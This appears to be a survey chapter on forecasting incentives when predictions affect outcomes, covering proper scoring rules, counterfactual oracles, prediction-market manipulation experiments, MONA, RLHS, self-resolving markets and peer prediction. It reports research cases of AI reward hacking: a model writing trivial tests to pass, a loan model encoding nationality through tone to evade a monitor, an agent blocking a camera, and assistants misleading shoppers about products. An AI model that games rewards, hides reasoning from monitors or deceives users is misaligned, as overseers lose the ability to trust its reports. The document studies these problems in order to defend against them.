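The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecast r doesn't affect p, the event's real chance. The expected score is −(r − p)² − p(1 − p), so under that assumption the forecaster controls only the first term. If publishing the forecast changes p, the forecaster can also raise the second term by pushing p toward 0 or 1.

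The log score has the same weakness. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.693 on an event with a 50% chance and −0.056 on one with a 99% chance. Raising the event's probability from 50% to 99% therefore improves the forecaster's expected score by 0.64, more than three times what the Bergen model gained from knowing that the chance of rain was 80%. Lowering the probability to 1% improves it by the same amount, so the forecaster benefits from making the outcome predictable whether or not that outcome is a good one.

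*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most research on scoring rules assumes this problem does not arise, and that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. A performative prediction breaks this assumption because it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

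Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper publishes the probability r, the chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

A forecast r is honest here if it is still right after people have read it, so that f(r) = r. There are three such forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives the expected log score for these and two other forecasts.

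| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | −0.302 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | −0.252 |

The paper gets its best score by publishing about a 97% chance of a bank run. This slightly overstates the danger and makes a run nearly certain. If the paper had published 10%, the chance of a run would have been 10%.

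A little calculus shows why honesty fails in general. The expected log score is f(r) ln r + (1 − f(r)) ln(1 − r), and its slope is

f′(r) ln(r/(1 − r)) + (f(r) − r)/(r(1 − r)).

When the forecast is honest, the second part is zero, but the first part is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or a small change in it would not affect the event. Otherwise the forecaster can score better by moving its report slightly away from the honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for every smooth, strictly proper score. If the way the world responds to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

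With the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the gap between the best-scoring report and the truth is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 50%. Suppose that each point added to a forecast raises the event's chance by a fifth of a point, and that 70% is the only honest forecast, meaning the only one that matches the chance it produces. The forecaster scores best on average by reporting 77%, which makes the real chance 71%. This gap of about five points is the largest the bound allows. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated worlds, the average distance between the reported and actual distributions was 0.10.

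In another version of Hudson's intensive-care example, the hospital gives extra care only to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Any forecast above 70% leads to a 20% death rate, and any other forecast leads to a 90% death rate, so no honest forecast exists. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of the patients die.

#### How a model could learn to steer

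Ordinary training on recorded events doesn't reward any of this, because the model's forecast comes too late to affect them. Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep only the models that score best, which favors models that steer, even if no training step does. A model trained on past events might carry its habits over to a setting where its forecasts can affect the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment.

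#### Changing the score

For yes-or-no questions, a different proper score can bring the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. But such a score penalizes errors very unevenly. Suppose that a one-percentage-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most half a point, and that the designer wants reports within one point of the truth. The score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct then penalizes a small error near 2/3 more than 60 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. If reports must be within half a point, the ratio is above 4,000. A model trained on such a score might forecast badly near 1/2, where errors are barely penalized. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any score with this accuracy has the same defect, and that no proper score can achieve such accuracy with three or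 more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no forecasts, in a model that includes audits.

Even a score that guarantees honesty favors either the highest or the lowest honest forecast, so in the bank example the forecaster might prefer the honest forecast of 90%.

Another approach is to improve the forecast while holding the world's response to it fixed, and then repeat. The newspaper would publish a forecast, measure how often runs follow, retrain the model on that frequency and publish again. A model that starts at 50% would move to 48% and eventually to 10%, while one that starts at 70% would move to 72% and eventually to 90%. Both final forecasts would match the actual frequency of runs, and neither result would be selected because it scores well. But the starting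 forecast would determine whether the bank ends up with a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle is a forecaster that predicts what will happen if nobody sees its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke raised the idea in 2017, and Hudson credits their work with starting the discussion of AI forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The overseer hides a random few of the forecasts, scores only those, and uses the rest. A hidden forecast can't change the event, so the honesty proof applies to it again. The forecaster must not know in advance which forecasts the overseer will hide.

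This works well for the hospital. When it hides a forecast, the patient gets ordinary care, and 90% of such patients die, so the model learns to predict 90%. Doctors need that number when deciding who should get extra care. But the patients whose forecasts are hidden miss out on extra care. If the hospital hides one forecast in a hundred, then for every 10,000 patients it gets 100 scored forecasts, and about 70 patients die who could have been saved.

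Hiding forecasts greatly reduces the data available for scoring, even when it harms nobody. It took 64 scored days to tell the 80% model for Bergen from the 60% model, so if only one forecast in a hundred is hidden and scored, it would take 6,400 days, or more than 17 years. Hiding more forecasts would shorten that time but leave the overseer with fewer forecasts to use.

The method also gives wrong answers when people's reactions to a forecast affect the outcome. Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%, the newspaper prints it, and by the formula above the chance falls to about 25%. Scoring never corrects this error, because the newspaper scores only the forecasts it doesn't print.

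Training on questions that have already resolved has the same effect without giving up any data, since nobody can influence the past. But it doesn't show what the model will do once people start to read its forecasts, because a model that only predicts gets the same scores on old questions as one that would steer outcomes if it could. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger calls the first a counterfactual oracle and the second a "Predict-O-Matic", and says that trainers would have to check which one they had.

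### What the joint score guarantees

Hiding forecasts removes the forecaster's influence, while the joint score Hudson proposes for decision makers keeps forecasters from gaining by that influence. With more than two forecasters, each one's final score is its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option and gets true forecasts for it.

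The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it starts from the fact that everyone's expected score is zero in any equilibrium. Suppose some forecaster makes an option look better than the best option really is, and the decision maker takes it. A rival can report the truth about that option without changing the choice of the decision maker, who looks only at the most favorable forecast. The rival would then expect a score above zero, so this was not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that everyone makes the best option look worse than it is. Any of them can get it chosen by reporting the truth about it, and would again expect a score above zero.

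The guarantee is weaker for options she doesn't take. A forecaster loses nothing by slightly distorting a forecast that nobody will test, but a very inaccurate one is risky, because a rival could make that option look attractive, get it chosen and profit from the error. To get honest forecasts for more options, she can choose at random among those she would be willing to take. This improves on the lottery in intensive care, which had to give every option some chance, because she never has to include a disastrous one.

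She also has to describe her options in enough detail. Hudson's example is a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecaster can still steer her toward a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal. Including the dish in each option removes this influence but creates many more options. She can repeatedly split them in half and keep the better half, so a million combinations need about 20 comparisons.

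The toy experiments used eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker, and deliberately let training improve a forecast's score through its effect on her choice. Without the joint score, the models became the most accurate about whichever action she took, because they had influenced her toward predictable ones. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and her results stopped improving. With the joint score, both kept improving. The two forecasters were either identical copies or two versions of one model with different random parts of the network switched off. The second arrangement was better at removing manipulation a model had already learned, possibly because small disagreements rewarded the more accurate version for getting its option tested.

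Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this zero-sum form can work for every set of preferences the decision maker might have. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

None of this helps the newspaper much. The method needs a separate forecast for each response. A hospital can list its own responses, but the newspaper would have to list those of thousands of depositors, and it doesn't choose what they do.

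### Pushing the price

A market divides influence over the forecast among many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader has only a small weight, the equilibrium price is close to an honest forecast even when the price affects the event. But traders may want to move a price for reasons unrelated to their score. Politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. One objection to the Policy Analysis Market, which its sponsors canceled in 2003, was that terrorists might trade to distract attention from their real targets.

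Economists usually reply that other traders will quickly undo a manipulation, because a wrong price is an opportunity to make money. Hanson, Oprea and others have studied the question in laboratories, but *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) notes that such experiments usually have a handful of markets, in which students trade on abstract questions such as the number of balls in an urn. Camerer's field experiment on horse racing, published in 1998, found that the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes, though he canceled the bets after about 12 minutes.

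Rasooly and Rozzi ran their own experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform that had about 10,000 active users at the time and whose traders used a play currency they could turn into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they assigned each market at random to one of three groups. They bought enough shares to raise the price by five points in the first group and to lower it by five points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

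| Time since the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and down | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

By the last date, 46 of the markets had resolved. Among the 771 that were still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

The pushes cost at most about two dollars each, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more to move. A manipulator also loses less than she spends, because she gets shares for her money. Suppose the platform's automated market maker starts with 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, which puts the price at 0.50. She can raise the price to 0.55 by spending about 105.5 units, and she receives 201 yes shares that pay one unit each if the event happens. If the event's real chance is 50%, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so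 her expected loss is about five units.

Their model gives two possible reasons why prices don't go all the way back. First, traders who dislike risk and have limited money bet too little to correct the price fully. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 1, trading had undone only about 40% of a push from 0.50 to 0.55 by the time it settled. Second, traders learn from the price, so a manipulated price persuades some of them that it is right. In the extreme case where they take the price as their own belief, the push never fades.

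The field results fit this fairly well. In markets where trading in the previous day had been above the median, traders undid 51% of the push within a week, compared with 19% in the others. They undid 47% on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where they could look up an independent forecast, and 23% on the rest. In markets with more traders than the median they undid 33%, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of them proves what caused the resistance, since busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

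The effect also appeared when traders used a currency they could redeem for dollars. In a follow-up from December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 such markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank over the next six days, but prices in the group they had pushed up stayed higher on every day they recorded.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average in the main experiment, and the pushes were modest enough to leave the prices plausible. A price of 95% on an obviously unlikely event would probably not last. But an overseer who asks a market about an obscure research plan will also get a small market. If she approves plans priced above 80%, someone who wants a plan approved would often find it worth a few dollars to raise its price by five points.

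A manipulated price can still turn out to be wrong when the question resolves, unless the manipulator can also influence the resolution. On Manifold, the user who writes a question usually also decides its answer. A trader who is that user, or who can sway them, can profit without affecting the event or predicting it correctly.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

An AI system that acts over many steps has more chances to tamper with the measurement than a forecaster who states one number. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should therefore stop rewarding such a system for its eventual results.

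Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase its immediate reward plus all later rewards, so it reinforces an early step that raises a later reward by corrupting a measurement. Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made before anyone sees its consequences. A tampering step therefore gains nothing from the corrupted measurement, and would have to look useful to the overseer when the system takes it.

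In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than return that answer. The model got a high reward, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. Training with MONA under the same supervision gave a lower measured reward but better code.

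In the second experiment, on hidden reasoning, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and switching the nationality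 on an application did not affect its performance.

The third was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks into the hole. This is the simplest case of a system interfering with the resolution of its own question, and the agent trained with MONA didn't do it.

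#### Letting the results back in

The protection works only if real consequences don't affect the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested a shortcut on the loan task, in which a frozen copy of the model finished each task and the result of its decision served as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through tone, and the hidden reasoning came back.

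They see a similar danger in approving steps by prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast that the model will get a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why the forecast was high. Accurate forecasts make this worse, because the traders are forecasting a reward that the model has learned to raise by cheating. To avoid this, the overseer would have to ask the traders to forecast something that cheating can't improve, and if she could measure that, she could have rewarded it directly.

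#### What approval gives up

Requiring approval brings back the limitation that outcome scoring was supposed to remove. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. The win at the end of the game showed that it was good. A system that recognizes a failing gearbox by its vibrations would have the same trouble, since the engineer has no reason to approve replacing it.

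They also accept that approval doesn't stop a model from manipulating the approver. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval of its present action, for instance by making a bad step look useful. Approval also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers. The newspaper's forecaster also takes only one step, so shortening its horizon wouldn't help if the newspaper still scored it by whether the bank had a run.

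They consider MONA probably unnecessary for systems like those of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. They worry that training a system against a monitor may teach it to avoid detection rather than to behave, as the loan experiment suggests. They suggest that developers consider MONA sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

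A compromise is to let the system plan a few steps ahead and use approval to account for anything later. In the grid world, an agent with accurate approval needed no planning of its own. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to solve the task at all. Over a range of planning horizons, it still pushed one block into the hole and left the camera alone, but at longer horizons it blocked the camera. The researchers could find the limit because they knew what the cheat was and how many moves it took.

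## Questions that resolve late or never

Suppose a prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if a new gearbox lubricant does no harm in its first ten years. The price is $0.80, and a trader knows that the right probability is 95%. She can expect to turn 80 cents into 95, but over ten years that is only about 1.7% a year. If she can safely earn 4% elsewhere, she won't buy shares to correct the price.

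At 4%, 64 cents grows to 95 cents in ten years, so she will buy only if the price falls below $0.64. She will bet the other way only if the price rises above about $0.97, because a share that pays if the lubricant does harm is worth five cents in ten years and about three cents now. The price can therefore stay anywhere between $0.64 and $0.97 even if every trader knows the right probability is 95%. If the question resolved in a month, the same traders would keep the price within about a third of a cent of $0.95.

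A sponsor could fix this by paying interest on the traders' stakes. A developer who trains a model on outcomes has a harder problem, because the reward may arrive years after she has replaced the model. She can still use the old question to train a newer model, but the answer may already be in that model's training data. The engineer also has to choose a lubricant now, before the outcome is known.

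Some rewards never arrive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for the answer after the quarter ends. The forecaster gets nothing if the firm fails, so she does best to report zero. Under the log score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% has an expected score of −0.095 if she reports honestly and 0 if she reports zero. Trainers would have the same problem if they asked a model to forecast an accident that would end its training.

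### Nearer events and random checks

The simplest remedy is to ask about an earlier outcome. The engineer could ask whether the oil's metal particle count will be normal after six months, and score the model then. But suppose the model thinks there is a 95% chance that the count will be normal and a 30% chance that slow corrosion, which the count doesn't pick up, will ruin the gearbox within ten years. It will honestly report 95%, and that number will not reflect the corrosion risk. If she uses this forecast to pick lubricants, she will favor the ones that do well on particle counts.

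She could instead score each year's forecast of the ten-year outcome against the next year's forecast, and the last one against the actual outcome. Each forecaster then gets its reward within a year. An honest forecaster expects the next forecast to equal its own on average if its successors are also honest and know everything it knew, so it should report what it believes. However, if every model in the chain wrongly believes that the corrosion is harmless, each forecast will confirm the one before it, and nobody will discover the error until year ten.

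Some answers are available now but expensive to obtain. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still makes honest reporting the best strategy when the sponsor scores only a random selection of the forecasts. Multiplying every expected score by the same probability doesn't change which report is best. A sponsor who wants to know which of ten published studies would replicate can collect forecasts on all ten, rerun one at random, and pay forecasters according to their scores on that one.

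This works as long as the forecaster can't tell which question the sponsor will check. But suppose an expert panel costs $15,000 for each research plan it judges, and an overseer has 1,000 plans a year. Checking 2% of them costs $300,000 and gives her 20 scored forecasts. It took 64 to distinguish the two rain forecasters in Bergen, so she would need more than three years to detect a similar difference between two models.

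Rare checks also weaken the incentive to do the work. If a careful investigation improves a forecaster's expected score by 0.19, a 2% chance of being scored reduces that gain to about 0.004. The sponsor can multiply the scores by 50 to compensate, but the rare, very large rewards make training noisier. If the panel often misses the flaws in a plan, the model will learn to predict the panel's judgments, as it would in market making, but with a more expensive judge.

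### Simulating the outcome

A trainer can also have a model simulate the outcome and show it to the judge before she gives her verdict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* on assistants that advise shoppers. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. A shopper who rates the advice before a television she bought arrives is rating her expectations, which an assistant can raise by exaggerating.

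In each training scenario, the assistant could see a table listing the price and eight features of three products, while the shopper could see only part of this information. One shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. The training went like this:

1. The shopper asks the assistant about the products.
2. The shopper buys one of the three or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, simulates what happens next. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
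4. The shopper, who now knows this, compares the service with that of another assistant and picks the better one.
5. The trainers adjust the assistant toward the preferred answers.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the shopper and the world model, and the assistants were Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They also trained ordinary assistants, without step 3. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The ordinary assistant told the shopper that two of them did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

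They then ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the ordinary assistant and ten used the one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could return the product.

| | Ordinary feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
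| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the shopper's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. The two assistants initially received nearly the same rating, so an overseer who looked only at immediate feedback could not have told them apart.

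The method works because the assistant's words can change what the shopper expects but not what the world model predicts about the product. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight generally reduces the problem even when the assistant's own world model simulates the outcomes, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a benchmark of made-up claims, the assistant trained with hindsight only on shopping scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained in the ordinary way.

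A simulation can't add knowledge that the world model lacks, though. A television's resolution can be looked up in a table, but no table lists which lubricants cause corrosion in year eight. If the world model wrongly predicts no corrosion, the simulated engineer will be satisfied with the lubricant, and training will reward the assistant for recommending it. Simulated hindsight therefore discourages a model from making claims more optimistic than its own forecast, but the knowledge behind that forecast has to come from another source. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations with many stages.

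### A judge who needs centuries

Market making can score a prediction before events resolve the question, but only after the judge has settled on an answer. A judge in 1690 might need far longer to make up her mind about liberal democracy than any judge needed in training.

Hubinger expected a predictor that really was trying to forecast the judge to average over different numbers of rounds. The weight in that average would fall exponentially for later rounds. If the mean is ten rounds, everything after the hundredth gets less than one part in 20,000 of the weight, so an argument that the 1690 judge would meet only after a thousand rounds would have almost no effect on the forecast.

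The commenter who had raised the 1690 question then raised a more urgent version. People might have to decide quickly whether to join a system of government run by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence trying to extort most of their resources. Judges might need orders of magnitude more time to settle such questions than they needed for any question in training. Hubinger replied under *AI safety via market making* that he would again expect deception if developers simply scaled up the methods of 2020, and that otherwise he would expect a model that pursued some odd substitute for the judge's settled view.

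Putting off irreversible decisions, as he preferred, doesn't help when someone else sets the deadline. He also hoped the problem would shrink as models improve, provided someone finds a way to make a model honestly report everything it knows. Such a method would solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and market making doesn't provide one.

### Markets that settle themselves

No event will settle whether liberal democracy is a good idea, either. The same is true of less grand questions, such as what would have happened under the plan that an overseer rejected, or whether a post counts as misinformation. For these, the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues replaces the missing answer with the report of a later forecaster. It runs as follows:

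1. The sponsor opens the market at a probability that everyone accepts as a starting point.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private information, and reports a probability once.
3. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α.
4. When it ends, the last forecaster becomes the reference forecaster, and her report r takes the place of the answer.
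5. The last k forecasters, including her, receive a flat fee.
6. Everyone else receives r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)), where q is the forecaster's own report and q₀ is the one before it.

The payment in step 6 is Hanson's market scoring rule, averaged using the reference forecaster's probabilities instead of scored on a known outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy payment because the cross-entropy between two forecasts is the expected log loss of one when the other gives the true probabilities.

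The random ending gives the last forecaster a reason to report honestly. If she knew she was last, she would know she'd get the flat fee whatever she said. Because the market might continue, she has to report as though it will. To score about 20 forecasters on average with k = 6, the sponsor would set α to 1/26, which would give each forecaster about a 21% chance of the flat fee and a 79% chance of being scored.

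Suppose the question is whether a plan is safe, and the market opens at 0.5. Each forecaster privately runs a different test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. A "safe" result multiplies the odds by 7/3, and an "unsafe" result divides them by 7/3. The market happens to end after ten reports, so four forecasters are scored.

| Forecaster | Private test | Report | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
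| 1 | Safe | 0.700 | 0.309 |
| 2 | Safe | 0.845 | 0.160 |
| 3 | Unsafe | 0.700 | −0.160 |
| 4 | Safe | 0.845 | 0.160 |
| 5 to 10 | Four safe, two unsafe | 0.967 at the end | Flat fee |

The third forecaster lost money by reporting honestly, but it was still the right choice. Given her test result, she put the probability at 0.70 and expected the final report to average 0.70, so her expected gain was about 0.07. If she had pretended that her test came back "safe" and reported 0.927, the later forecasters would have believed her and raised their reports, but seven independent tests would have corrected much of the error. She would have expected to lose about 0.05.

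#### Why the reference has to be far away

A forecaster who is scored against a later forecast can sometimes profit by misleading the later forecaster. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster's information can lead her to a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, and in this case it leads her to 0.49. The second forecaster knows almost nothing, and her information can only multiply the odds by 0.99 or 1.01. If the first reports honestly, the second reports about 0.49, and the first scores −0.693 before any comparison with the opening price. If the first reports 0.99, the second believes her and also reports about 0.99, which raises the first's score to about −0.055 because two near-certain forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

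Hiding a forecaster's report from the reference forecaster creates the opposite problem. Suppose the forecaster's test leads her to believe 0.70, and the reference forecaster has only one other test of the same kind and so will report either 0.70 or 0.30. The forecaster expects that report to average 0.53, so her own best report is 0.53. If the reference forecaster has six tests, her best report is 0.61, and it approaches 0.70 as the number of tests increases.

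In both cases, the solution is to give the reference forecaster much more independent information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the most a forecaster can shift her expectation of the final report away from her honest belief shrinks at least exponentially with k. In the example with 70% tests, each extra forecaster lowers this limit by about 8%. Their main theorem is that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if k is large enough, so nobody can gain by misreporting if she expects everyone else to be honest.

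If every forecaster's test is right 70% of the time, their formula gives k = 6. It gives a much larger number when the tests are unequal, about 1,500 later forecasters if some tests are right 90% of the time and others only 55%. These numbers are enough to guarantee honesty, but smaller ones might be too.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are risk-neutral, update their beliefs perfectly, and know this about one another.
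- They start from the same prior beliefs and know how everyone's private information relates to the answer.
- Different private information leads to different beliefs, so others can work out what a forecaster saw from what she reported.
- Once the answer is fixed, one forecaster's private information tells you nothing about another's.
- Nobody's information is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

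Under these assumptions, a forecaster can contribute knowledge that it can't put into an argument. The model that recognizes failing gearboxes could report 90% without explanation, and later forecasters would update because they knew how reliable such reports are. But someone has to establish that reliability, and for the gearbox model it came from a track record on questions whose answers became known.

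Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the market on people or models. They call empirical tests the most important next step.

#### Could the price be a bubble?

Unlike an ordinary prediction market, a self-resolving market pays out based on a later opinion rather than an event. A skeptic could object that its prices therefore depend only on what traders expect others to believe, like the price of a painting that people buy only to resell.

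The objection has some merit. Suppose the forecasters come to expect that everyone will say 0.99, whatever their tests show. The first one moves the price from 0.50 to 0.99 and earns 0.64, far more than the 0.08 she could expect from honestly reporting a 70% test. Everyone after her repeats 0.99 and earns nothing, but honestly moving the price to 0.70 would lose 0.31, so nobody has a reason to deviate.

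Srinivasan and colleagues accept that such equilibria exist but consider them less plausible because everyone except the first forecaster gets zero, less than they could expect if everybody were honest. They also describe an equilibrium in which all the forecasters swap the meanings of yes and no, which works exactly as well for them as honesty. They think people are very unlikely to coordinate on that. Copies of one model might find it easier to coordinate.

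Scoring every forecaster against the same final report rules out a worse case. Suppose the sponsor instead scored each forecaster against whoever came six places later, so that payments arrived sooner. Forecasters could then alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each would match the report she was scored against and differ as much as possible from the person before her, and the payments would be infinite.

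The sponsor can also choose people it trusts as the last k forecasters. Everyone before them then expects an honest reference, so honest reporting is the best strategy all the way back to the first report. If the sponsor can sometimes find out the real answer, random checks also help. Suppose everyone believes 0.70 and there is a 5% chance that the sponsor will score the reports against the truth. If the others say 0.99, the best report is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.976. If they all reason this way, the common report keeps falling toward 0.70, the only report that is best when everyone gives it. Random checks are impossible for questions that nobody can ever answer, so the sponsor has only the trusted forecasters.

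### Other ways of paying for agreement

The simplest way to score an answer without knowing the truth is to reward people when they agree. Lehmann describes a computer game that did this to label images. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. A player who recognized an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx", because her partner probably wouldn't know the species. Rewarding agreement gets people to report what they expect others to say.

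Peer prediction pays a forecaster according to how well her answer predicts someone else's. Suppose two inspectors examine a bridge. If one finds cracks, there is an 80% chance that the other will too. If one finds none, that chance is 10%. The sponsor converts the first inspector's report into the matching forecast and pays her its log score when the second report comes in. If she found cracks, she expects to score −0.50 by reporting them and −1.86 by denying them. The scheme fails if both inspectors always say "cracks", whatever they see, because each then scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, which is better than the honest score.

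The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks everyone for an answer and a guess at how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares, and guesses are scored separately for accuracy. If every reviewer predicts that 15% will call a plan unsafe and 30% do, those who said "unsafe" gain ln 2, or 0.69, for their answer, and those who said "safe" lose 0.19.

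Rewarding answers that turn out more common than the group predicted encourages honesty, because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. They should therefore expect their honest answer to be rewarded. The original scheme needs many respondents who share the same prior beliefs. With ten reviewers, a single answer shifts the actual shares by ten percentage points, so each reviewer has some control over her own score.

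Reciprocal scoring puts forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. A group's median is often more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so each group has some reason to aim for the truth. The method fails when both groups share a misconception, because they earn the full reward for agreeing on a wrong forecast.

The evidence for reciprocal scoring is better than for most such schemes. In a trial that Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. Those paid by reciprocal scoring made significantly more accurate forecasts than those with no incentive to be accurate. But the researchers told the reciprocal scoring group that they would earn the most by predicting what a team of superforecasters would say. The result shows that people try harder when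 they have to match experts, and is weaker evidence about two ordinary groups that predict each other.

Lehmann examined more than 25 schemes and concluded that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business. There are few experiments, and their results are mostly weak. The main obstacle is that people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. This is less of a problem for AI systems, because training can reinforce the behavior a scheme rewards even if the model doesn't understand the scheme.

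A trainer could also score a model for consistency with itself, which requires no peers. If a model gives a 70% chance that a plan is safe and a 50% chance that it isn't, someone could sell it a share that pays $1 if the plan is safe and another that pays $1 if it isn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, and the trainer could use the model's 20-cent loss as a penalty. But a model that says 50% to everything would avoid the penalty. So would one that gives false but consistent answers, like the predictor in Shah's example that answered both 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8.

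### A test on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, using questions from 85 domains. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns

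ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If the expert's probability for the first participant's answer rises from 40% to 60%, the second participant earns ln 1.5, or 0.41. Every participant takes a turn in each role, and no one needs to know the correct answer. The idea is that a well-informed participant helps the expert predict a poorly informed one much more than the other way around, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

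Qiu and colleagues made an eight-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by fine-tuning it. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. It worked better than training on the verdicts of language models that judged the answers directly, including one with seven billion parameters.

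They also compared how well the two methods detect dishonest models. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap between the expert and the participants grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. If this holds up, it is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the supervisor is by definition weaker than the model it supervises.

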